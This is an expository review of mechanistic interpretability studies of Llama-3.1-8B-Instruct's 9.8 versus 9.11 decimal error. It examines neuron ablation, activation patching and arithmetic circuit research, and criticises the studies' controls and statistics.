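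The descriptions cover only a neuron's strongest activations, so they may leave out the ones that matter here. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attribution can be active at lower levels, on kinds of text that the description doesn't cover. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to "John 3:16" and weakly to any two numbers with punctuation between them. Its description would be about Bible verses, but its effect on a question about 9.8 and 9.11 could come from the weak response.

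### Estimating what each neuron contributes

To find the neurons behind a particular answer, Monitor uses attribution. For a neuron with activation a and a chosen output token t, the formula is

attribution = a × ∂ log P(t) / ∂a.

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the log-probability of t changes when the activation changes slightly. Unlike a neuron's direct contribution to a logit, it includes effects that pass through later layers. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much log-probability t would lose if the activation went to zero.

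Suppose the model has reached the point where "11" and "8" compete, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and ignore all other tokens. A neuron has an activation of 2. Each unit of activation raises the logit of "11" by 0.3 and lowers the logit of "8" by 0.1. The gradient of log P("11") is the change in that token's own logit minus the average change over both tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

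0.3 − (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.1)) = 0.16.

The attribution is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. It is positive, so the neuron supports the wrong answer.

This estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the neuron's activation falls to zero. If each unit of activation keeps moving the logits by the same amounts, switching the neuron off lowers the logit of "11" by 0.6 and raises that of "8" by 0.2. The log-probability of "11" then falls by 0.40 instead of the estimated 0.32. Its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40, which makes "8" the more likely answer.

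In real models the estimate can also be too high. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about neurons in Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, reports that a similar score picks candidates well but overestimates the effect of large changes, because of normalization and interactions in later layers. Attribution is therefore useful mainly for shortlisting neurons.

### From single neurons to concepts

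A shortlist can contain hundreds of neurons, so Monitor passes their descriptions to another AI system. Transluce calls this system an AI linter, after the programs that flag suspicious lines of code. The linter groups neurons with related descriptions and points out groups that look irrelevant to the question. Sandoval, who later used the tool, says that the neurons most suspected of causing the error with 9.8 and 9.11 were those related to the September 11 attacks and those related to Bible verses.

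These groups make intuitive sense, but people are also most likely to notice and pursue groups that appeal to them. Meng and colleagues found clusters with no evident connection to the question, such as one about climbing. Choi and colleagues say the linter sometimes misses informative clusters.

After settling on a concept, the user types a phrase, and Monitor searches the whole model for the neurons whose descriptions match it best. In their larger test, Meng and colleagues zeroed the activations of the 500 best matches, about one neuron in 900.

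They therefore chose these neurons by their descriptions, having used attribution only earlier to help suggest the concept. Some of the 500 may be inactive on decimal questions, so zeroing them would do nothing. The number is also arbitrary. If the model has only 80 neurons that mostly respond to Bible verses, the other 420 are looser matches, perhaps for religion, quotations or numbered passages.

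### The test on 1,280 questions

The test compared X.Y with X.Z, where X ran from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9, and Z from 10 to 13. That gives 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 pairs. Meng and colleagues put each pair, in both orders, into two question templates, for 1,280 questions.

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 random neurons | 54–57% |
| 500 neurons that best match Bible verses | 76% |
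| Neurons for three concepts combined | 79% |

The write-up gives 79% for the combined set in its table but 77% in its text. With either figure, combining three concepts adds little to the result for Bible verses alone.

Chance can't explain the improvement of 21 percentage points, or about 270 more correct answers. If the 1,280 questions were independent, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be about 1.4 points. Each pair of numbers appears four times, so they aren't, but even 320 independent questions would give a standard error of only 2.8 points. Sandoval describes the result as a 21% cut in the error rate, but errors fell from 45% of the answers to 24%, a cut of almost half.

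When Z also had a single digit, as in 9.8 and 9.6, the model was right every time. It can therefore interpret the question correctly and compare decimals of equal length. Its errors begin when the second number has two digits after the point.

But Z changes in two ways between these tests: it gets longer, and it crosses 10. Every pair in the main test has one number below 10 and one at or above it, and Cacioli found extra separation between the activations for whole numbers at that boundary. He also cites a 1981 study by Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu in which people's reaction times jumped at multiples of ten when they compared two-digit numbers. Testing pairs such as 9.12 and 9.8, 9.12 and 9.80, and 9.12 and 9.13 would help separate the effect of unequal length from the effect of crossing 10.

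The score of 55% before any intervention is also ambiguous, because it is close to what guessing would give. A model could reach it by failing on nearly half of the number pairs, or by failing on almost all pairs in one template and almost none in the other. A model that always chose the second number would score exactly 50%, since every question appears in both orders. One template may well cause most of the errors, because the prompt's format strongly affected this model in Sandoval's tests. If so, the 500 neurons may have more to do with how the model processes that template than with how it processes decimals. Separate scores for each template and each order would show whether the errors depend on either one.

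### Why random neurons are a weak comparison

The random sets show that switching off 500 neurons isn't enough by itself to improve the model. They are weaker evidence that the improvement is related to the Bible, because a random set will usually miss every neuron that matters for the task.

A model's ability to add can depend heavily on a few neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) re-examines 28 neurons in layer 18 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been instruction-tuned. Zeroing these neurons reduces the model's accuracy at addition from about 94% to 23.6%. If 500 neurons were chosen at random from the whole model, the chance of including any of the 28 would be about 3%. Comparing decimals is a different task, but if it depends on similarly few neurons, zeroing random sets would leave accuracy almost unchanged, as it did in Monitor's test.

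A stricter comparison would switch off neurons that are about as active on these questions as the Bible-verse neurons and come from the same layers, but have unrelated descriptions. Another would switch off the 500 neurons that best match some other phrase, such as "sports scores", "phone numbers" or "section headings", which all involve numbers with punctuation, or "cooking", which mostly doesn't. If switching off the sports-score neurons also raised accuracy to 76%, there would be no reason to treat the Bible-verse neurons as special.

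Meng and colleagues acknowledge this gap, presenting the work as a technical demonstration and saying they did not run detailed ablations or controls. They also mention possible overfitting. If researchers choose a concept after seeing that it fixes the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11, and then test it on very similar pairs, they may have found neurons that happen to help with this one kind of question.

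### Distraction and mixed neurons

Meng and colleagues suggest that the model may be distracted when too many concepts are active at once. On this account, the verse neurons do harm by adding irrelevant activity, and it doesn't matter that verse 11 comes after verse 8. Switching off an active climbing cluster might also help. Switching off random neurons would not, since few of them are likely to be active on the question. The result for random neurons is thus expected under both the distraction account and the verse account.

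Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one kind of text, also make the experiment harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues report that users of Monitor found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining such neurons, sorts the passages that activate a neuron most strongly into groups and describes each group separately. A neuron with one group of Bible references and another of numbered instructions would need two descriptions, but Choi and colleagues' database gives each neuron only one for its positive activations.

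Labels for other units in the same model vary with the system that writes them. Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring models' internals, includes features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled one feature at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "lists and sequences", while OpenAI's o4-mini described it as responding to Bible-style verse references. Both could be reasonable summaries, because a verse reference is a position in a numbered sequence. For a second feature at the same layer, Gemini's label is "religious texts", while o4-mini's refers to chapter and verse markers such as "1:16".

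If the 500 neurons mainly represent religion, it is hard to see why they would affect a comparison of decimals. They could easily favour 9.11 if they represent positions in numbered sequences, but then software versions and section headings would activate them too, and the Bible would be only the most recognizable example of such text.

### The shorter number is always right

Another weakness of the test's design is that the correct answer is always the number with one digit after the point, because Y lies between 6 and 9 and Z lies between 10 and 13. A program that always picked the shorter number, without comparing the values, would score 100%.

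This matters more for the repair than for measuring how often the untouched model fails, because zeroing neurons can change which tokens the model tends to produce. Verse numbers often have two digits, so a verse neuron might raise the logits of all two-digit tokens. Switching it off would then make one-digit answers more likely on any question, which in this test always moves the model towards the right answer.

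Let m be the logit of the shorter number minus the logit of the longer one. The model chooses the shorter number when m is positive. In this invented example, zeroing the neurons adds 0.6 to m on every question and has no other effect. The researcher asks about each pair twice, once for the bigger number and once for the smaller. The model ranks the two numbers the same way both times, so before the neurons are zeroed, m is positive for one question and negative for the other.

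| Pair | "Bigger?", before | "Bigger?", after | "Smaller?", before | "Smaller?", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | −0.4, wrong | +0.2, right | +0.4, wrong | +1.0, wrong |
| 7.6 and 7.12 | −1.1, wrong | −0.5, wrong | +1.1, wrong | +1.7, wrong |
| 14.9 and 14.10 | +0.3, right | +0.9, right | −0.3, right | +0.3, wrong |
| 3.7 and 3.13 | +0.8, right | +1.4, right | −0.8, right | −0.2, right |
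| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 75% on "Which is bigger?", much like Monitor's result, but falls from 50% to 25% on "Which is smaller?". Zeroing the neurons has not made the model any better at comparing decimals, because that would raise accuracy on both questions.

Asking for the smaller number is the most useful control because the numbers stay the same and only the correct answer changes. Pairs such as 9.1 and 9.22, where the longer number is larger, are harder to interpret. If switching off the neurons made the model prefer shorter numbers, it would favour 9.22 less strongly. The same would happen under the verse account, because verse 22 comes after verse 1 and the neurons would have been pushing towards the right answer. The two accounts differ mainly in whether the model still gets these pairs right. After a true repair, the model should still get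 them right by reading the numbers as decimals.

Two further controls would test other parts of the claim. The first would have the model compare 9.80 and 9.11, which are the same length, so a preference for shorter numbers can't help. The second would ask it whether verse 9:8 or verse 9:11 comes later. If the neurons represent the order of Bible verses, switching them off should make the model worse at this question. If it still answered perfectly, the label would be misleading or the model would have another way to order verses.

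Accuracy rose from 55% to 76%, but the shorter number is always correct in this test, so we can't tell whether the model compares decimals better or has become more inclined to give short answers. Any shift in preference was too small to decide every question, since accuracy stopped at 76%. The verse explanation can also overlap with the short-answer one, because neurons that represent the numbers as verses would favour the longer number in every pair.

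### What the dates predict

The existing questions are enough to check whether dates contribute to the error. In a date with the month first, X is the month, so only the 768 of 1,280 questions with X from 1 to 12 can be read as dates. If dates do contribute, the untouched model should do worse on these questions than on those with X from 13 to 20, and switching off date neurons should help mainly when X is 12 or less.

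The verse account predicts no such break, because several books of the Bible have more than 20 chapters. If the day comes first, the date account instead predicts a break in Z. Questions with Z = 13 should be easier than those with Z = 12, because there is no thirteenth month.

A breakdown by X and Z would separate the questions that the overall scores combine. A gradual change could occur because larger numbers are rarer, but a sudden improvement between 12.11 and 13.11 would be much harder to explain without appealing to dates.

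Date neurons might also be active because the standard header of a Llama chat includes two dates, one for the end of the model's training data and one for the current day. Choi and colleagues placed this header before the web passages they used to describe the neurons. If the test questions had the same header, the model would have processed two dates before it reached the first decimal. Running the questions with and without the header would show whether it has any effect.

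### Later work on the same model

No published study seems to have repeated the 1,280-question test. Sandoval came closest. He downloaded Monitor's code, ran it on the same model and listed ten neurons that respond to the tokens of 9.11. He then selected eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 that were more active on a failing prompt than on a working one, and fixed their activations at values from 0 down to −5. He did the same with eight random neurons from the same layers.

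In a second experiment Sandoval tried to steer the eight neurons towards their values on the working prompt. If a is a neuron's activation on the failing prompt and b its activation on the working one, he replaced a with

a + α(b − a),

for values of α up to 10. This never corrected the answer. He concludes that the same neurons take part in right and wrong answers, so that nobody can remove the error by adjusting them.

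This is weak evidence against the Monitor result. Sandoval changed eight neurons, whereas Meng and colleagues changed 500, and he chose his by comparing prompts instead of searching for Bible verses. Among the ten neurons he lists, no activation differs by more than 0.12 between the two prompts, so there was little to steer. His account is also inconsistent. He treats a difference of 0.064 in one neuron as meaningful but a difference of 0.113 in another as too small to matter. And the prompt he calls the working one in this experiment begins with "Q:" and ends with "A:", the format that failed every time in his main results.

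*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Transluce, suggests a better way to run the original test. It uses the same neuron descriptions but a different attribution method, which treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed when computing the gradient so that the contributions add up consistently from layer to layer. Its main evaluations replace activations with averages, because setting neurons to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

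Their results support the idea that small groups of neurons can control an answer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons account for nearly all of the model's preference for verb forms that agree with a singular or plural subject. In the instruction-tuned version, they studied questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The database associates one neuron with the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling that neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 examples.

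The Dallas question also shows why a fitting description isn't enough to show that neurons affect the answer. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups. Scaling the activations of five groups changed the model's top prediction, but scaling the sixth, whose descriptions concern states in general, did not. A "Bible-verse" label alone is weaker evidence than high attribution and a relevant description together, and the 500 neurons in Monitor's test didn't need high attribution to be selected.

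To run the equivalent experiment for the decimal error, researchers would first select neurons by attribution on many number pairs, then group them by description and replace each group's activations with their averages. They would score the model on two versions of every question, one asking which number is bigger and one asking which is smaller. They could also repeat the experiment on models other than Llama, since Neuronpedia now offers data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models. If Bible-verse neurons were among the main contributors in several models with different training data, that would support the diagnosis much more strongly than one experiment on one model.

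## Transplanting activations from a correct run into a wrong one

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with one from another run, usually a run that ended in a different answer. Copying activations from a correct run into a wrong one shows which of them are enough to correct the answer, whereas switching off a neuron shows what the model does without it.

### How activation patching works

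The method needs two similar prompts, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on the working prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the failing prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the failing prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and read the answer.

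Researchers then repeat the third run for every component they want to test.

They can also measure how far each component moves the answer, even if the answer doesn't change. Let m be the logit of "8" minus the logit of "11" at the point where the two tokens compete. Zhang and Nanda's score is

(m_patched − m_failing) / (m_working − m_failing).

The score is 0 if the copied activation has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the working run's margin, m. Suppose m is +2.5 in the working run and −2.3 in the failing run, and copying one component raises it from −2.3 to −1.1. The score is 1.2 / 4.8 = 0.25, so copying the component closes a quarter of the gap between the runs, though the model still answers 9.11.

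Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying activations from a correct run into a wrong one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary to keep that answer. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads can supply the information the model needs. Restoring one head then repairs the wrong run, but corrupting one head leaves the correct run intact.

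Patching can only locate what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, and copying them from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that process the language. A component that has the same activations on both prompts won't show up, however much it contributes to the answer.

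### One question in three formats

Sandoval varied the prompt format and kept the numbers the same. His plain prompt is "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" followed by "Answer:". The question-and-answer prompt has "Q:" before the question and "A:" on the next line, and the chat prompt puts the question between Llama's standard markers for a user's message. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the plain prompt correctly and failed on the other two.

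Sandoval reports 1,000 runs per format and a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for his later repair of the error. That interval assumes independent trials, but he ran the model at temperature 0, which always picks the most probable token, so he effectively tested each prompt once. He also gives the error rate in the chat format as 95% in one place and 100% in another, but a rate of 95% is impossible if the model produces the same output every time.

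Sandoval labels the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the working one in his neuron experiments. This may be a mistake, since his list of exact templates agrees with the main text. But anyone repeating the work would have to know which prompt supplied the saved activations.

The plain and chat prompts differ both in layout and in how freely the model can begin its reply. After "Answer:", the model is expected to give the number immediately, whereas in chat it can start with anything. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick random numbers, separates these effects by adding a condition in which the chat reply already begins with "Answer: ". The same control would show whether Llama fails in chat because of the markers or because it can start its reply differently. It wouldn't explain the failure in the question-and-answer format, where the model is also expected to answer immediately after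 "A:".

### Reading the answer at a middle layer

Before copying any activations, Sandoval used the logit lens to look for the layer where the two runs diverge. The logit lens converts the residual stream after a middle layer into token probabilities, which the model normally does only after the last layer. This gives a rough estimate of what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

At layer 25 of 32, the most probable token in the plain format was "9", at 22.2% according to the paper's text and 58.5% according to a figure. In the question-and-answer format, the most probable token was "both", at 36.5%, and "9" had 0.3%. Sandoval concludes that at this layer the right answer becomes fixed in the plain run and the error becomes irreversible in the question-and-answer run.

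The readings don't support this conclusion, because 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with the token "9". They show that the two formats lead to different openings, but not which number the model favours. A better test would apply the logit lens after the model has produced "9." and compare the scores for "8" and "11".

### Copying whole layers, then only attention

Sandoval first copied the full activations of a layer from the plain run into the question-and-answer run. The model produced gibberish, such as "://://php". He tried this at several layers and over a range of layers, and concluded that the two formats use incompatible representations.

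Misaligned tokens could also explain the gibberish. Sandoval copied each saved vector onto the token at the same position in the other prompt, but the "Q:" in that prompt pushes the rest of the question back. If "Q" and ":" are one token each, the vector saved at "11" in the plain prompt overwrites the vector at the "9" before the decimal point in the other prompt. Every vector after the start of the prompt would be in the wrong place, and the model might fail even if the two formats used identical representations. Zhang and Nanda avoid this problem in their token-replacement tests by using pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens.

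Next, Sandoval copied only what the attention heads add to the residual stream and let the neurons process it as usual. At layer 10, this changed the answer to 9.8. Copying the attention output at layer 9 or 11, or the output of layer 10's neurons, did not. When he copied layer 10's attention output in the opposite direction, from the question-and-answer run into the plain run, the model made the error. If both results hold up, layer 10's attention is sufficient to restore the right answer to this question and necessary to keep it.

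It is unclear whether he copied the heads' outputs, as the main text describes, or their attention weights, as the reproducibility notes specify. Attention weights determine how much each head draws from each earlier token. Copying outputs would transplant information from the plain run, while copying weights would change which positions the heads draw from but still take the information from the failing prompt. The misalignment affects both versions, so the successful repair is as hard to interpret as the gibberish.

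The patch may have made the model prefer the first option rather than compare the decimals correctly. In the repaired question, 9.8 is both the first number and the larger one, so either change would produce the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch can improve the logit difference just by damaging the model in general, because the damage weakens its preference for the wrong answer.

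One useful control would be to ask about "9.11 or 9.8", so that the correct number comes second. Another would be to copy layer 10's attention from an unrelated prompt in the plain format, such as "What is the capital of France? Answer:". If that also changed the answer to 9.8, the copied activations wouldn't need to contain information about decimals to correct it.

### The claim about even-numbered heads

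Sandoval then copied subsets of layer 10's 32 heads, numbered 0 to 31. He reports that copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads corrected the answer, but copying seven or fewer never did, and no set of odd-numbered heads worked. He infers that even heads handle numerical comparison and odd heads do other work.

A head's number has almost no significance in a transformer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula, in which the model joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix W. This is the same as a sum,

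head₀W₀ + head₁W₁ + … + head₃₁W₃₁,

where each Wᵢ is the part of the matrix that applies to head i. If we swap two heads together with all their weights, the sum stays the same, but an even head has become an odd one. Llama 3.1 restricts the swaps slightly, because its heads share some weights in groups of four neighbours. Each group still contains two even and two odd heads, and swapping those changes nothing.

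If 16 of the 32 heads really did compare numbers, and the heads were numbered arbitrarily, the chance that those 16 were exactly the even-numbered ones would be about one in 600 million. Even if we knew that each group of four contained two of them, the chance would be about one in 1.7 million. An error in the experiment is much more likely. For example, if the code split the layer's attention output into 32 slices after multiplying by W, the slices wouldn't correspond to heads, because W would already have mixed the heads' outputs.

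The paper's statements about the heads conflict. The introduction says that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset achieves even partial success. A figure shows each even-numbered head succeeding by itself, while a table says that single heads always fail. Head 27, an odd-numbered head, has the largest difference in attention between the two formats.

The reported number of tests is also implausible. Sandoval says he tried every combination of one to 16 heads within each group, with 50 trials of each. That makes 131,070 combinations and about 6.5 million runs, but he reports "more than 3,000" trials in total and four to five hours of computing. Finishing in five hours would take more than 360 runs per second, with an eight-billion-parameter model processing one prompt at a time.

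A sharp threshold at eight heads would not be surprising by itself. In the earlier example, the margin was −2.3 in the failing run and +2.5 in the working run. If each of 16 heads adds 0.3, seven heads bring the margin to −0.2 and eight bring it to +0.1, so the answer flips at the eighth head even though it contributes no more than the others. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences over right-or-wrong scores partly for this reason. The same objection applies to Sandoval's other threshold, that the repair works only when he replaces at least 60% of the attention pattern.

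For any eight heads to succeed and any seven to fail, though, the eight weakest heads would need a larger combined effect than the seven strongest, so all 16 would need nearly equal effects. Kadem and Zheng review earlier experiments that found large differences between heads. A few heads were specialized, and researchers could remove many others with little effect on performance.

Sandoval's explanation for the threshold doesn't work either. He used a sparse autoencoder to identify five features that must all be active for a correct comparison, and says that each even head activates two or three of them. He argues that eight heads always cover all five features, while seven guarantee only four. But choosing one head for each feature would cover all five with at most five heads, so by his account some sets of five heads should repair the answer.

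The feature descriptions are also unreliable. Sandoval says that feature 25523 at layer 10 detects the question-and-answer format and is 1.53 times as active in the failing run. In an appendix, he gives almost the same ratio for feature 25523 at layer 13 and describes it as a numerical feature. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so these are different features that happen to have the same number.

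He also says that layer 10 stands out because its heads attend strongly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Heads often do this when they contribute little. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura et al., 2026) examines attention to the first token as one sign of an inactive head, and finds that measuring the size of a head's output identifies inactive heads that this sign misses. Measuring output size at layer 10 would show whether those heads do much on the decimal question.

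### One repaired pair

Sandoval tested five pairs of numbers, two of which Llama got wrong. The transplant corrected 9.8 versus 9.11 but never 10.9 versus 10.11. He nevertheless writes that the intervention succeeds whenever the error appears, "80% of tested pairs", and an appendix counts four of the five pairs as successes, including three that Llama had already answered correctly.

Sandoval's table lists the plain-format answer for 10.9 versus 10.11 as "unclear", so the experiment had no clearly correct run to copy from and can't test the repair on this pair. That is a more likely reason for the failure than Sandoval's suggestion that the tokenizer treats two-digit numbers differently. Llama 3 stores both 9 and 10 as single tokens.

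The study therefore shows the repair on only one question, in one order, on one model. No independent replication seems to have appeared, and the paper's links to saved activations and a demonstration contain a placeholder instead of a username. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a news item from Sandoval's university, repeats the claim about even heads and adds that accuracy rose by 60%, but in the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace.

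The effect of prompt format is the study's most credible finding, because anyone with the model can check it in minutes. The role of layer 10's attention is plausible but needs a properly aligned test. The claim about even and odd heads is probably wrong.

### Can both diagnoses be right?

Meng and colleagues attribute the error partly to neurons associated with Bible verses, whereas Sandoval attributes it to the format of the prompt. Their methods made this difference likely. Meng and colleagues could only find concepts because they searched for neurons by concept. Sandoval compared two formats of the same question, so he could only find components that respond to format. If verse neurons are equally active in both formats, he would miss them even if they push the model strongly towards 9.11.

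Both diagnoses could therefore be true. Verse neurons might favour 9.11 in every format, while the plain format strengthens the correct comparison enough to outweigh them. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found a similar competition behind another error, unbalanced parentheses. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, attention heads and neurons independently promoted different answers, and the model failed when the faulty components outweighed the sound ones.

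The question-and-answer format might also act through the verse neurons, with attention at layer 10 passing on information that makes these later neurons treat 9.11 as a numbered reference. Researchers could test this by combining the two interventions on the failing prompt. The table shows the result expected under each possibility, assuming that copying layer 10's attention raises the margin in favour of 9.8.

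| Intervention on the failing run | If the format acts through verse neurons | If the two influences are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy layer 10's attention from the plain run | verse neurons become less active | verse neurons stay about as active |
| Copy attention, but hold verse neurons at their failing values | most of the improvement disappears | the improvement remains |
| Copy attention and switch off verse neurons | little further improvement | further improvement |

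The second row is a form of path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for testing whether one component acts through another. The test should include only verse neurons in layer 10 or later, because attention at layer 10 can't affect earlier neurons within the same pass. Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, with the question in the same position. The researchers would also need to test many pairs of decimals in both orders and record the margin for each one.

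## Circuit studies of arithmetic and where its errors come from

An error can occur when a normal mechanism fails, so it helps to know how a model does arithmetic correctly. Researchers have worked this out in some detail for whole numbers, mostly for addition and subtraction. They look for a circuit, a small set of connected units that carries out a particular behaviour.

### Many small rules that vote

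Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They used four-token prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those the model completed correctly. They then used activation patching, copying in activations from a different arithmetic problem, to find the components that affected the answer.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the model's layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

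When Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers, they often saw a recognizable pattern. One neuron in layer 24 activates strongly on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of tokens in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number, or when the two numbers are the same. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule, although a match only required more than 60% overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts the rule covers.

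Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". For a problem such as 226 − 68, each neuron slightly raises the logits of many possible answers, and the model outputs the number with the highest total. No single neuron computes the answer. When the researchers zeroed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The drop wasn't larger partly because the remaining rules still raised the logit of the right answer.

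The model doesn't seem to replace these rules with a proper algorithm as training continues. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published intermediate versions, such neurons already did most of the arithmetic by step 23,000 of 143,000.

### How the votes can go wrong

The following invented example shows how a calculation can go wrong even though most of the rules work. Each row shows how much one group of neurons adds to the logits of three candidate answers to 226 − 68.

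| Rule | 158 (correct) | 168 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Result is even | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Result is between 140 and 160 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Result is between 160 and 190 (weakly active by mistake) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The model correctly answers 158. Suppose the neurons for results between 140 and 160 respond only weakly to this pair of numbers and add 0.3 instead of 0.9. The totals become 3.4, 3.6 and 1.5, so the model answers 168, which has the right last digit but the wrong tens digit. Llama 3 stores 158 and 168 as single tokens, so it has chosen the wrong complete number rather than miscalculating one digit.

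To find out why Llama 3 8B gets some arithmetic wrong, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts it answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. On average, the failed prompts had more neurons associated with them, which is evidence against the idea that too few rules applied. These neurons added less to the correct answer's logit on the failed prompts. This supports the idea that the rules apply but their neurons respond too weakly, though the difference was small.

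The comparison counted only support for the correct answer. In the invented example, the model answers 168 instead of 158 partly because some neurons are active when they shouldn't be, and counting only support for 158 would miss them. Such neurons matter for the decimal error because the Bible-verse diagnosis is about neurons that support the wrong answer.

An error may also begin before the votes, if attention doesn't bring the numbers to the final position. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, gave sums of three numbers to GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model that got at most 12% of them right. Using the logit lens, they found that in 62% of the samples at most one of the three numbers was ever the top prediction after an attention step. They suggest that too little information reached the final position. But often only one number appeared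 in sums of two numbers as well, and the model was good at those, so a number can evidently be present without the logit lens showing it.

### Two paths to 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division of work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to, say, 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

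When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. This isn't the computation the researchers traced. The model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had learned to do it some other way. A chatbot's explanation of why it chose 9.11 may also not describe how it got that answer.

If the two-path account is right, a low estimate combined with a correct last digit would give an answer exactly ten too low, such as 85 instead of 95. This fits the errors that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B, but they studied a different model adding seven numbers, so the match is only suggestive.

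Arora and colleagues found comparable units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used in the Bible-verse experiment. They gave it all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose attribution reliably separated the sums ending in that digit from the rest. The neurons for the tens digit were less precise, and Arora and colleagues think these neurons may actually estimate the size of the whole sum.

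### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

Lindsey and colleagues drew the two paths as an attribution graph, a diagram of one run of a model on one prompt. Its nodes represent the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs. An arrow from one node to another shows how much the first contributed to the second.

Polysemantic neurons would make such a diagram hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained another network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces the computation that turns an MLP's input into its output rather than re-expressing existing activations. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with the transcoder and traced the steps in this replacement model.

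The weight of an arrow is simple to calculate in a linear system. If a feature for "6 plus 9 in the last place" has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation raises a feature for "the sum ends in 5" by 0.4, the arrow between them has a weight of 0.8. Real models aren't linear, so the researchers make a linear version by holding the nonlinear parts at the values they took on one prompt, which means each prompt needs its own graph.

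The trained replacement does not fully match the original MLPs, and Arora and colleagues object that the difference ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret. Researchers therefore have to confirm hypotheses drawn from a graph by intervening on the original model.

Because the graph holds attention weights fixed, it also can't show why an attention head drew on one token rather than another, only what information the head moved. Sandoval's experiments may indicate that the prompt's format changes the answer by changing where heads attend. If so, a graph of the failing prompt would omit the reason for the decimal error.

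### Scoring a circuit

Researchers judge a proposed circuit by what the model does with it and without it. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits. They record m for the full model, for the model with every unit replaced by its average activation, for the circuit alone and for the model without the circuit. Arora and colleagues use two scores:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

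completeness = (m_without − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour by itself, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains without it. Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.2 with everything averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then 3.6 / 3.8, or about 0.95. If m is still 2.1 without the circuit, completeness is 1.9 / 3.8 = 0.5, so the rest of the model can produce half of the behaviour by itself.

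Nikankin and colleagues report that their arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 before they narrowed it down to individual neurons. They measured this on sums the model got right, using the correct answer's logit as a share of the highest logit. We can learn little about wrong answers from such a score. To explain the decimal error, a circuit would need to score well on prompts where the model answers 9.11, with m defined as the wrong token's lead.

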